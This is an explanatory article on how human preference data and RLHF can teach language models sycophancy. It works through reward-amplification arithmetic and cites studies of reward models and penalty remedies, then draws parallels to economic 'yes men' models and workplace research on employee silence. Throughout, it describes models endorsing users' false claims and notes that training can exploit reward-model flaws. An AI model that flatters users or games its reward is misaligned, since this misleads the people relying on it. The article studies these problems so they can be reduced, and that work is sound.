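# Human feedback protocols that reward warranted disagreement from AI systems

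## How preference data teach a model when to disagree

A human feedback protocol is the procedure an AI developer uses to collect people's judgements of a model's replies and train the model on them. It covers who judges the replies, what instructions they get, what they see on screen, what question they answer, and how the developer pays them and checks their work. The judges, known as raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users who click on the better of two answers. The preference data are the records of which reply was preferred.

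Developers train models on human preferences because nobody can write down a complete rule for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. People also tend to prefer agreement, so a model trained on their choices can learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, a habit commonly called sycophancy. A protocol that guards against sycophancy has to reward the model for disagreeing with users who are wrong without teaching it to argue with users who are right. Organisational researchers have spent decades studying what looks like a related problem, employees who notice a mistake and don't tell the boss, and their findings may suggest remedies.

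### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model on example questions and answers until it replies like an assistant instead of continuing the text. Second, the developer collects preference data and uses them to train a separate reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. Third, the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

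Suppose a user writes that they are putting their savings into an account at 5% a year, so the money will double in ten years. At 5%, compounded yearly, $1,000 grows to only about $1,629 in ten years and takes about 14.2 years to reach $2,000. The assistant drafts two replies, and a rater picks one. The first congratulates the user on a sensible plan and repeats the ten-year figure. The second says that the plan is sound but the doubling will take a little over 14 years, and shows the calculation.

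The reward model turns many such picks into scores. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters. If d is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If 60 raters in 100 choose the congratulations, the best-fitting scores put that agreeing reply ahead by about 0.41. That difference doesn't show why the raters chose it. Some may have liked the warmth, and others may have believed the ten-year figure themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) discusses both possibilities.

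The third step can then turn a mild preference into a strong one. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one, where β stands for how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the assistant initially gives each of the two savings replies half the time. With β at 1, it gives the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who chose it. With β at 5 the figure is 88%, and at 10 it is about 98%. Real training involves far more than two replies and never follows the formula exactly, but a preference shared by six raters in ten can still produce a model that almost always agrees. If the 60 had chosen the correction instead, the same arithmetic would have produced a model that almost always corrects.

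In the same analysis, only comparisons between a reply that agrees and one that corrects can create a reward gap between agreement and correction. If both drafts congratulate the saver, the rater's choice may teach the model something about tone or length, but not about whether to correct the figure.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies increased agreement on prompts where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. The percentage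 comes from quiz-like questions and replies written on instruction, so it may not apply to someone asking for advice about their savings plan.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. A program could confirm the figure of 14.2 years, but it would have more trouble judging whether the model should have raised the error at all, or how gently. Those judgements still come largely from preferences. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), but the training signal still comes from the raters' choices.

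### Two errors, and why a protocol must measure both

If the user instead says, correctly, that savings at 5% will double in about 14 years, the agreeing reply is the good one, and a reply that "corrects" the user to some other figure does harm.

Warranted disagreement means correcting, qualifying or resisting a user's claim or plan when the facts or the stakes call for it. In the first version of the savings message, endorsing the ten-year figure or letting it pass is what Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, call inappropriate agreement. In the second version, challenging the 14-year figure is inappropriate pushback. This distinction keeps agreement itself from counting as a fault, since the model should agree with the user in the second version.

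A test that uses only the false version of a claim cannot distinguish a model that recognises errors from one that contradicts everybody. SycoDrift, a test set by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, has categories for invalid, contested and unverifiable claims but none for plainly valid ones. Its main measure counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that argued with every user would do well on it.

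*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that reducing sycophancy can also reduce a model's agreement with true statements. Buchan presented a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user said in one trial that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round. Buchan then altered the model's internal activity in a direction meant to reduce sycophancy. The model had been agreeing with both sides on matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, and this indiscriminate agreement collapsed. But agreement with correct statements of established fact also fell, by 20%. Testing only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already agreed with them less than 6% of the time. Testing both sides also helped distinguish flattery from a consistent preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books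 are better than films, but this was not flattery, because it disagreed about as often with a user who said the reverse.

Buchan's intervention involved no raters. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, where they trained four small open models with DPO on preference data. They tested how a model responds when a user replies to its first answer. In the savings example, if the model has said 14.2 years and the user replies, with no argument, that they think it's ten, the model should keep its answer. If the model has said ten and the user supplies a note on compound interest, it should change its answer. Training that rewarded standing firm often made models worse at changing their answers when they should. On a fact-checking dataset, one model gave in to bare pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but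 also became about 50 points less likely to accept good evidence. Conversely, training the same model to accept evidence on arithmetic problems made it 15.0 points more likely to do so, but also 11.7 points more likely to give in to bare pressure.

Rewarding both behaviours together helped that model, which improved on both in three of four datasets. But another model, which had seldom given in before, gave in more often in three of the four after the joint training. The trade-off looks like a strong tendency in these small models rather than a fixed rule. Before any of this training, all four models accepted the same evidence less readily when the user presented it as their own opinion than when it was labelled as a reference note.

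Researchers still dispute whether the two behaviours are one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. The two rates rose and fell together across models and when the experimenters applied simple remedies for sycophancy, which suggests that a model less open to users is also less open to evidence. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the link depends on reply length. When a model has no room to finish its reasoning, caving and self-correction behave like two outcomes of one tendency to change the answer. With enough room, they separate and self-correction becomes the larger effect, so some of the apparent trade-off may come from short replies. Both papers still recommend reporting useful changes of mind alongside harmful ones, and by the same reasoning, a protocol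 that gives rewards and includes the ten-year message also needs the 14-year message.

### Claims that no sum can settle

Anyone with a calculator can settle the savings example, but calculation can't settle much of what users say. The scheme of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has seven labels for claims, which may be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested among experts, religious or value-based, or unverifiable because they concern a private experience. The same saver could make claims that fit most of these labels. "It will double in 14 years" is only partially valid if the saver is counting on what the money will buy, since inflation will reduce that. Whether to invest the money or pay down a mortgage first is open to reasonable argument. If the saver refuses interest on religious grounds, that isn't a mistake for a model to correct, and the model cannot check "I've always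 been anxious about money."

Raters sometimes need a standard other than whether the reply agreed with something false. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a bid for reassurance; the reply must shift towards that cue; and the shift must reduce accuracy, scrutiny or proper uncertainty. In their example, a researcher complains that an adviser is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is surely clear enough for a top conference. A reply that names the introduction's strengths and suggests checking it against likely objections passes. A reply that calls the adviser too cautious and advises against spending more time on the introduction fails, even though nobody can prove it false. Warmth alone is never enough to fail a reply. When three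 annotators applied the rule to 48 items, their agreement on the final label was moderate (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the rule is usable but still requires judgment.

Specialists disagree about the boundary too. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 researchers in this and related fields. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem and 88.7% that RLHF or similar preference learning is its main cause, though these figures reflect informed opinion rather than measurement. The researchers varied widely in which of 24 behaviours they rated as sycophantic. The average ranking was very stable, but the reliability of any single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean that the experts were interchangeable. They agreed most about behaviour towards a user's *positions*. Dropping a correct answer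 under pushback got the highest rating. They also rated explicit flattery as sycophantic, but placed softer conduct towards the user as a person, such as a deferential tone, near neutral. Raters told only to mark down sycophancy would probably each interpret the instruction differently. Inappropriate agreement is a narrower category, and it mostly covers behaviours on which the experts' views converge.

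### Employees and models

In workplace research, *upward voice* is an employee's voluntary expression of a concern, idea or disagreement to someone with more authority. *Employee silence* is knowingly withholding one, so a person with nothing to report isn't silent in this sense. *Psychological safety* is the belief that speaking up will not be punished or held against the speaker. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced the team version, a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, and found that it was associated with more learning behaviour in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety is different from getting along, since a close-knit team can suppress disagreement, as Psych Safety's summary of the same title points out.

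*The ASIR Courage Model* (2026) draws a tempting parallel with AI, interpreting AI sycophancy as a system-level analogue of organisational silence. The proposed correspondence is as follows.

| Workplace | Training | What the match would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Model | What each one says depends on what has paid, as well as on what each can work out |
| Leader who hears the concern | Rater who judges the reply | Raters who welcome correction get more of it |
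| Performance appraisal | Reward | Changing what counts in the score changes how often errors get challenged |
| Silence about a known problem | Endorsing a claim the model can identify as false | The right answer appears when the pressure to agree goes away |
| Psychological safety | No settled counterpart; perhaps a record of rewards in which warranted correction does not lose | Removing the penalty for correction brings more correction |

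This is a hypothesis to be tested row by row. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) finds that human and AI sycophancy both involve disproportionate agreement and suppressed dissent, but have different causes. People flatter to advance their interests within a known hierarchy, whereas an AI system has no self-interest in the ordinary sense and no fixed rank, and its agreement comes from training data and objectives. The leader's row has a separate problem, because a boss who hears bad news often also appraises the person who delivered it, while a paid rater may be judging a correction aimed at someone else.

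The fourth row is the easiest to check. A tester can ask the model how long savings take to double at 5%, without hinting at what the user believes. If the model answers 14.2 years but endorses ten when a user proposes ten, it had the answer available and did not give it, which is roughly what silence means for an employee. If it answers ten both times, its arithmetic is wrong, and the research on speaking up would not be expected to help.

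## Formal models of why evaluation breeds agreement

If rewards shape what an employee or a model says, it should be possible to work out when they favour agreement. Economists did this first for employees. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how a firm that wants only accurate information can end up paying its workers to agree with their supervisors. Shapira and colleagues reach a similar result for RLHF, but they assume only a training process that favours high-scoring replies, not an employee with a motive.

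### Paying a worker to match the supervisor

Suppose a firm needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design setting, and nobody will ever observe the true answer. A worker can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. His supervisor can't see how hard he works, but she has a rougher estimate of her own.

In *Why Yes Men*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the supervisor has nothing to compare the worker's report with except her own estimate, so she can reward effort only by paying more when the two are close. This encourages work because both estimates track the same truth, and a careful worker will land close more often than a careless one. But the worker can also earn the money by finding out what the supervisor thinks.

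The supervisor in this model would rather have the worker's independent finding, and she doesn't enjoy flattery. The worker is under pressure to conform because the firm uses incentive pay to get effort out of him. A flat wage would remove that pressure, but it would also remove his reason to work. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and keep the worker honest. The problem arises even with workers who care only about their average earnings, whereas the usual economic case for weak incentives is that workers dislike risky pay.

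Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, find that when supervisors play favourites, firms make pay less sensitive to performance and rely on bureaucratic rules. They warn that checking the supervisors' decisions directly can create yes men too. An AI developer who checks raters against a senior colleague's answers could create yes men in the same way.

### An illustration with three signals

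A simplified example, which is not Prendergast's own model, shows how large the distortion can be. Before anyone investigates, all values of the number are equally likely (a flat prior). The worker and the supervisor each receive a signal equal to the true number plus an independent random error with variance 1. The worker also glimpses the supervisor's signal, perhaps through a remark in a meeting, and the glimpse adds another independent error with variance 1. His pay falls with the squared distance between his report and the supervisor's signal.

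To estimate the truth, the worker should weight each piece of evidence by the inverse of its error variance. His own signal has error variance 1. The glimpse has error variance 2 relative to the truth, because it contains the supervisor's error as well as its own. He therefore puts weight 2/3 on his own signal and 1/3 on the glimpse.

To estimate what the supervisor thinks, the worker should reverse the weights he would use to estimate the truth. His glimpse of her signal differs from it by only one error, while his own signal differs from it by both his error and hers. If his signal is 10 and the glimpse is 4, the honest report is 8 and the report that pays him most is 6.

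The size of the distortion depends on how clearly the worker sees the supervisor's signal. Here are the reports for the same readings of 10 and 4:

| Error variance of the glimpse | Honest report | Best-paid report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the supervisor states her number) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| No glimpse | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the worker has no information about the supervisor's signal, his best guess at it is his best guess at the truth, so he loses nothing by reporting honestly. If the supervisor tells him her signal, he does best to repeat it.

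A supervisor who understands this can partly correct for it, but she still loses information. Her own signal has an error variance of 1. If she could combine it with the worker's raw signal, the variance would fall to 0.50, and with his honest report it would fall to 0.56. With the best-paid report it falls only to 0.83, because much of that report repeats her own opinion. This fits Prendergast's prediction that conformity leads to more centralised decisions, since the supervisor gains less from asking the worker.

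The glimpse also weakens the incentive to investigate carefully. Suppose a careless investigation has an error variance of 4 and a careful one has an error variance of 1. With no glimpse, care reduces the expected squared distance from the supervisor's signal from 5 to 2. With the original glimpse, care reduces it only from 0.83 to 0.67, so the same rate of pay rewards care about one-eighteenth as much. A careful worker can then earn more by studying the supervisor than by improving his own signal equally. Cutting the glimpse's error variance from 1 to 0.25 reduces the expected squared distance by 0.44, while the same cut in the error variance of his own signal reduces it by 0.11.

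In this example, any positive bonus for closeness, however small, makes 6 the worker's best report, which helps explain why a firm might drop the bonus instead of trimming it. The bonus's size matters if the worker also dislikes misreporting. If his dislike of straying from 8 counts as much as the bonus for approaching 6, he reports 7. Cutting the bonus to a third of its size then moves his report to 7.5. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a better-designed contract can secure both effort and truth, so the trade-off between them isn't inevitable.

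### Hiding the evaluator's view, or adding evidence

The simplest remedy is for the supervisor to withhold her opinion until the subordinate has reported. The Overcoming Bias post points out that real bosses often make their views plain. It suggests that they do so to show dominance, or because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The post offers no data for either explanation, but the second depends on who evaluates the supervisor, which the model leaves out.

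Secrecy also has costs. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, study a manager who may have useful information and must decide whether to share it before a worker investigates. The worker benefits only if the final estimate proves close enough to the truth, which events later reveal, so he gains nothing by echoing the manager. In their example, a drug company's clinical trials show whether its design was good enough.

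In their model, sharing may still lead the worker to work less, because once he has the manager's information, his own effort makes less difference to whether the project succeeds. But the information also makes his work easier, because he can search in the right places and avoid repeating hers. The manager should share when this saves him a lot of effort, and may prefer to conceal when it saves little. If she claims to know nothing, however, he suspects that she may be holding something back and works less anyway. A manager who could commit to a policy in advance would share more often.

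A trained model has no obvious counterpart to the worker's dislike of effort, so that part of the argument may not carry over, but the benefit of sharing information probably does. A note on compound interest would help a model calculate that savings at 5% take 14.2 years to double. Telling it that the rater believes the answer is ten years would only help it please the rater. A protocol can give the model the rater's evidence while withholding her opinion.

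Alternatively, the supervisor can take a fresh measurement of the truth that the worker hasn't seen, and pay for closeness to that instead of to her own signal. In the example with readings of 10 and 4, the best-paid report is then 8, the honest one, however noisy the measurement is, as long as its errors are unrelated to anything the worker can see. If she pays for closeness to the average of the measurement and her own signal, the best-paid report is 7, so the measurement helps most when it replaces her signal entirely.

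### How training amplifies a small preference

RLHF can produce agreement even if the model never guesses what anyone thinks. As in the savings example, each of the model's original replies gets a weight of e^(β × score), where β is the strength of optimisation. In their main theorem, Shapira and colleagues show how much this weighting changes the frequency of any behaviour, including agreement with a false belief. The change equals the covariance between the behaviour and the weight, divided by the average weight, both calculated over the original model's replies. Covariance is positive when two things tend to occur together, so agreement increases exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights.

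For a reply that either agrees or doesn't, the theorem reduces to

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing replies, m₀ is the average weight of corrections, and Z is the average weight of all replies.

Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time and the original model agrees with 30% of mistaken users. For simplicity, let all agreeing replies share one score and all corrections share another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If a correction has weight 1, then at strength 1 an agreeing reply has weight e^0.20, or 1.22, and the average weight is 1.07. The agreement rate rises by 0.21 × 0.22 / 1.07, which is about four percentage points. Greater strength produces much larger changes:

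| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Before training | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 45% | 30% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

A lower β is the closest analogue here to Prendergast's weaker incentives. It limits the damage from biased raters, but also limits whatever good the training would have done.

The factor p(1 − p) makes a model's initial confidence important. It is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time, but only about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune to amplification. With the same 55% of raters, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches about 3% at strength 5 and 7% at strength 10. Training the model to know the facts firmly before collecting preferences should therefore help, though strong enough optimisation would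 still weaken the protection.

When β is small, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on average scores. It rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition. A developer can check this condition easily, but it becomes unreliable as β grows, because the exponential weights favour the highest scores. In a case built on their counterexample, every agreeing reply scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth scores 5. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so a small β increases agreement. At β = 1, the few high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight, and an initial agreement rate of 30% falls to about 7%. A few flattering replies with extremely high scores could have the opposite effect.

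Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several replies. Only the ranking of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps. If every agreeing reply outscores every correction by 0.20, the best of four replies agrees unless all four are corrections. For a model that agrees 30% of the time, the probability of four corrections is 0.7^4, or 24%, so the agreement rate rises to 76%. Real scores overlap, which would make the effect smaller.

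### How raters' choices become scores

Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the raters by defining a bias statistic for each prompt. For every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correction, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply into log-odds, then average the results. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited, this statistic equals the mean gap between the two replies' scores.

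The bias they describe favors whatever the user has said, not one side of a debate. The statistic can be positive both for a user who supports a policy and for one who opposes it. A developer who balances a dataset between the two sides may therefore still teach the model to agree with users on both sides.

Because the statistic averages log-odds, a few lopsided results can outweigh many narrow ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons, its average score can be lower than that of correction. Suppose nine agreeing replies in ten are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is outrageous and wins only 1%. Raters choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons, but the average score gap is −0.09.

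By the exact formula, agreement falls only if the optimisation is extremely light (β below about 0.1), although an auditor who looked only at that average would expect it to fall at higher strengths too. At β = 5, agreement rises from 30% to about 75%, because training eliminates the outrageous replies and makes the mild ones more common. A protocol that has raters penalise only gross flattery could therefore produce a model that agrees just as readily in a more moderate tone. Raters also have to mark down ordinary, pleasant replies that leave a mistake uncorrected.

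Raters' choices may not fit any consistent set of scores, because people can prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct four replies with such a cycle, where the bias statistic is about +0.32 but the fitted reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower on average. They also prove that a positive statistic guarantees agreement a higher average score if the reward model reproduces raters' choices closely enough, but this condition is strict. If all the relevant preference rates lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.20 is certain to carry over to the reward model only when the model's average error is below about 1.8 percentage points.

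These theorems assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. In practice, reward models learn from limited samples, and training can exploit flaws in them unrelated to the raters' opinions.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest change that would stop the amplification. They require that training must not make agreement with a false belief more common than it was in the original model. Many possible models satisfy this rule, and they look for the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The developer can reach it by subtracting an amount λ from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief, where

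λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative.

When 55% of raters prefer agreement, λ is about 0.20 at every strength, which exactly cancels the gap the raters created. When 45% do, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. The penalty only prevents the model from endorsing more mistakes than before, so in the 55% case the model still endorses the mistakes of three users in ten, as it did before training.

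To apply the penalty, the developer would have to know which users are mistaken and which replies endorse the mistake. If the penalty applied to every prompt, it would also discourage the model from confirming correct claims, such as that savings earning 5% a year double in about 14 years. Endorsement can also be hard to detect, since a reply can imply agreement through its framing without stating it. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors and that a model trained against it may exploit them.

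Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This holds agreement steady only on average, so the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

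### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This finding rests mainly on questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one.

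The three reward models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. They favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts, so greater size didn't remove the problem within this range. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models trained on private data, and those models could behave differently.

The researchers produced the agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user's stance without acknowledging that the user might be wrong, and the correcting replies by instructing it to put factual accuracy first. The agreeing replies may therefore also have been more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured preference for agreement could be a preference for that style. A few questions also fit the test poorly. One example in the paper is a question about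 the model's favourite colour that suggests blue, which leaves little to correct.

The best-of-N test addresses part of this concern. Its replies came from a different model without instructions to agree or correct, yet the sign of the gap measured on staged replies correctly predicted whether agreement would rise or fall. The test is still modest, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the winning replies.

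Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of Llama 3 agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before. This matches the theory, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show that rater bias caused the change.

### Who judges, and what they know

The two theories make different assumptions about the evaluator's mistakes. In the three-signal example, the supervisor's errors are random and average out to zero, so hiding her view is enough to make honesty the better strategy. Raters' errors, however, may follow a pattern. If many people believe that savings at 5% double in ten years, raters will tend to share the user's mistake and reward answers that repeat it, even if the model has no information about the raters.

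When the user who made the claim also picks the better of two replies, both problems occur. The user has stated their view outright, as in the top row of the signals table, and is likely to prefer the reply that matches it. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic models than labelling by independent raters would, but they haven't tested this. Independent raters would help less if the bias comes mainly from kindness, since a stranger may also prefer the reply that seems more supportive of the user.

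The assistant has to see the user's claim to answer it, but a protocol can have someone other than the user judge the reply, and have that person answer the underlying question before reading what the user believes. When the rater is likely to share the user's misconception, independent evidence such as a worked calculation matters more than hiding the user's belief from the rater.

The amplification arithmetic suggests that even partial use of such evidence could have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply without evidence, but only 20% prefer it when they see the calculation. Showing the calculation to two in seven raters would lower the overall share to 45%. At strength 5, the model would then agree with about 14% of mistaken users instead of 54%.

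If the protocol left raters with even a slight preference for responses that contradict a user's valid claims, training would amplify that preference too.

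## Interviews and surveys on why employees stay silent

In Prendergast's model, workers conform because they earn more by doing so. Researchers have also used interviews and surveys to ask employees what they kept from their bosses and why. Some answers concern pay and promotion, but many concern reputation, friendship or a sense that speaking up would change nothing.

### Forty interviews

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. The employees worked in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries, and were also part-time MBA students at a large urban university. The interviewers asked whether they felt comfortable raising problems with those above them, whether they had ever felt unable to, and what they thought would have happened if they had spoken up.

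Thirty-four of the 40 employees had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. About half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up, so most of those who did had also kept quiet at least once.

Fifteen people had stayed silent about concerns over the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 14 about problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it, and 11 about pay. Nine had stayed silent about their disagreement with a policy or decision, eight about ethics or fairness, and seven about harassment or abuse. Of these, voicing disagreement with a policy or decision is the closest to telling a user that they are wrong.

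Most people gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | People (of 40) | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperience or low rank | 13 | Being new, young or junior |
| Fear of a negative label | 12 | "Troublemaker", "complainer", "tattletale" |
| The organisation itself | 12 | A steep hierarchy or an unsupportive culture |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 | Losing trust, favour or access to information |
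| Futility | 10 | Nobody would listen, or nothing would change |
| Fear of retaliation | 9 | Losing a job or a promotion |
| Harm to someone else | 8 | Upsetting or embarrassing a colleague |
| A poor relationship with the supervisor | 8 | A distant or unsupportive boss |

Milliken and colleagues treat rank, the organisation and the supervisor as background conditions that make bad outcomes seem more likely, so they report fear of being labelled as the leading concern. Only one more person named it than named damage to relationships, and each of the next three concerns was named by one person fewer than the one before, so another sample could easily produce a different order. A later survey report, *Speaking Truth to Power* (2019), gives some support to the top of the list. Its respondents' strongest reasons for silence were fear of being perceived negatively and fear of upsetting or embarrassing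 others. It also found that senior people tended to believe, often wrongly, that their juniors were speaking up.

People worry about being labelled a troublemaker because the label outlasts the conversation. Milliken and colleagues use the interviews to piece together an account of how this happens, which they describe as speculative. In this account, coworkers who hear that someone is a troublemaker begin to read even an innocent question as an attack. They trust that person less, leave them out of discussions and cooperate less, until the supposed troublemaker struggles to do the job at all.

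Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be careful after a rebuke, but others had only seen or heard what happened to someone else. One woman said nothing to her boss because a colleague had already tried and got a dismissive answer.

The interviews depend on memory, and the volunteers were fairly young. The interviewers also asked for detailed stories only about times when people stayed silent. People who do speak up may fear being labeled just as much, so the study can't establish which fears lead people to stay silent.

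### Powerlessness and unspoken rules

Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan combined a laboratory experiment, which can give stronger evidence of cause, with two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), they found that people who feel they have little power relative to others at work are more likely to withhold what they know. The effect was significantly smaller when employees saw their supervisor as open to input. Low rank, the most common reason for silence in the earlier interviews, may therefore matter less under a boss who seems willing to listen.

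But some employees stay silent even when they have good opportunities to speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, attribute part of this to taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first identified these beliefs through interviews at a large corporation, then used surveys to check how widely people held them and to develop measures of five:

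- People who helped create a process will take offence at suggestions for changing it.
- You shouldn't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- You shouldn't raise problems in front of your boss's own boss.
- You should take an idea to your boss privately before mentioning it in public.
- Pointing out problems will hurt your career.

The five beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for other known causes. They also affect more than whether employees share bad news. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson recalls that the interviews, with more than 230 people at a high-tech multinational, showed that employees routinely held back good ideas too.

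People following such a rule may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's explanation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Employees can often state the rule if asked, but they don't notice how it affects what they do.

Detert and Edmondson trace these beliefs to early experience with parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues argue in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that current workplaces shape them too. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams in Portugal and found that differences between teams accounted for about 23% of the variation in these beliefs. Teams that rated their manager as more open held the beliefs less strongly. Stronger beliefs went with more reported silence, from both fear and resignation, even after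 the researchers controlled for the manager's openness.

Across teams, a manager's openness correlated more strongly with resigned silence (−0.78) than with fearful silence (−0.53). An approachable manager may therefore make speaking up seem less pointless as well as less frightening. However, all of these measures came from the employees' own answers, and an employee who is unhappy at work might give gloomy answers about the manager, the risks of speaking and their own silence.

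### Why silence and voice need separate measures

An employee either raises a particular issue or stays silent about it. Over several months, though, an employee who notices many problems may raise many of them and stay silent about many others, while one who notices few will do little of either.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much employees speak up and how much they hold back. Speaking up was more closely related to perceived impact, the belief that doing so can change something, while silence was more closely related to psychological safety.

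Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, reports that perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the analysis could predict, and safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These are shares of the predictable variation, so they don't mean that safety explains 85% of all silence. Sherf and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have one motivational system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats, and that voice depends mainly on the first and silence on the second.

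The researchers found the same pattern when they followed employees for six months. Perceived impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that voice and silence cause those perceptions, although something else, such as a new manager, could still change all four.

If Sherf and colleagues are right, a boss who stops punishing bad news but never acts on it should expect employees to hide less, but not necessarily to make many more suggestions. Employees may offer plenty of ideas to a boss who acts on suggestions, yet still hide the most sensitive problems if that boss punishes people for causing embarrassment.

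### A large literature with uneven evidence

Morrison returned to the subject in a 2023 review of 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* reports that researchers have proposed so many links between leadership and employees speaking up, with such inconsistent results, that Morrison found it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders". Some of these links also change direction. For example, employees speak up more as they grow closer to their boss, but past a certain point, greater closeness can make them speak up less.

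Formal channels such as suggestion boxes can also have mixed effects. Employees with more access to these channels reported using them for helpful ideas but becoming more selective about raising anything that might disturb harmony. Fear explains only part of the silence. A study of 33 countries found that employees in cultures more accepting of hierarchy stayed silent more out of resignation and consideration for others, but no more out of fear.

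Critics from industrial relations object that researchers in this field consider only the kinds of employee voice that serve management, and largely ignore unions and works councils. Morrison partly accepts this, and adds that the standard questionnaires have no items on reporting fraud, harassment or other misconduct. The same objection could apply to preference data, since an AI system can get credit for disagreeing only when raters value the disagreement.

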